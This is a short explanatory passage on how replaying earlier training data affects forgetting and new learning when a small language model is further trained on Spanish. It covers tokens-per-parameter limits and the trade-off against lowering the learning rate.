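Replay can also slow or prevent new learning if a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish. With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, the model could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English. With 17,000, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A strong penalty also kept heavily trained models from reaching the target within 100 passes through the data. Developers already train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens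 per parameter to make them cheaper to run, so those models may be the hardest to update without forgetting.

When a model has room to learn, replay can save training time. Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate with little forgetting, although each step also processed some replay text, by default a quarter as much as the new text.
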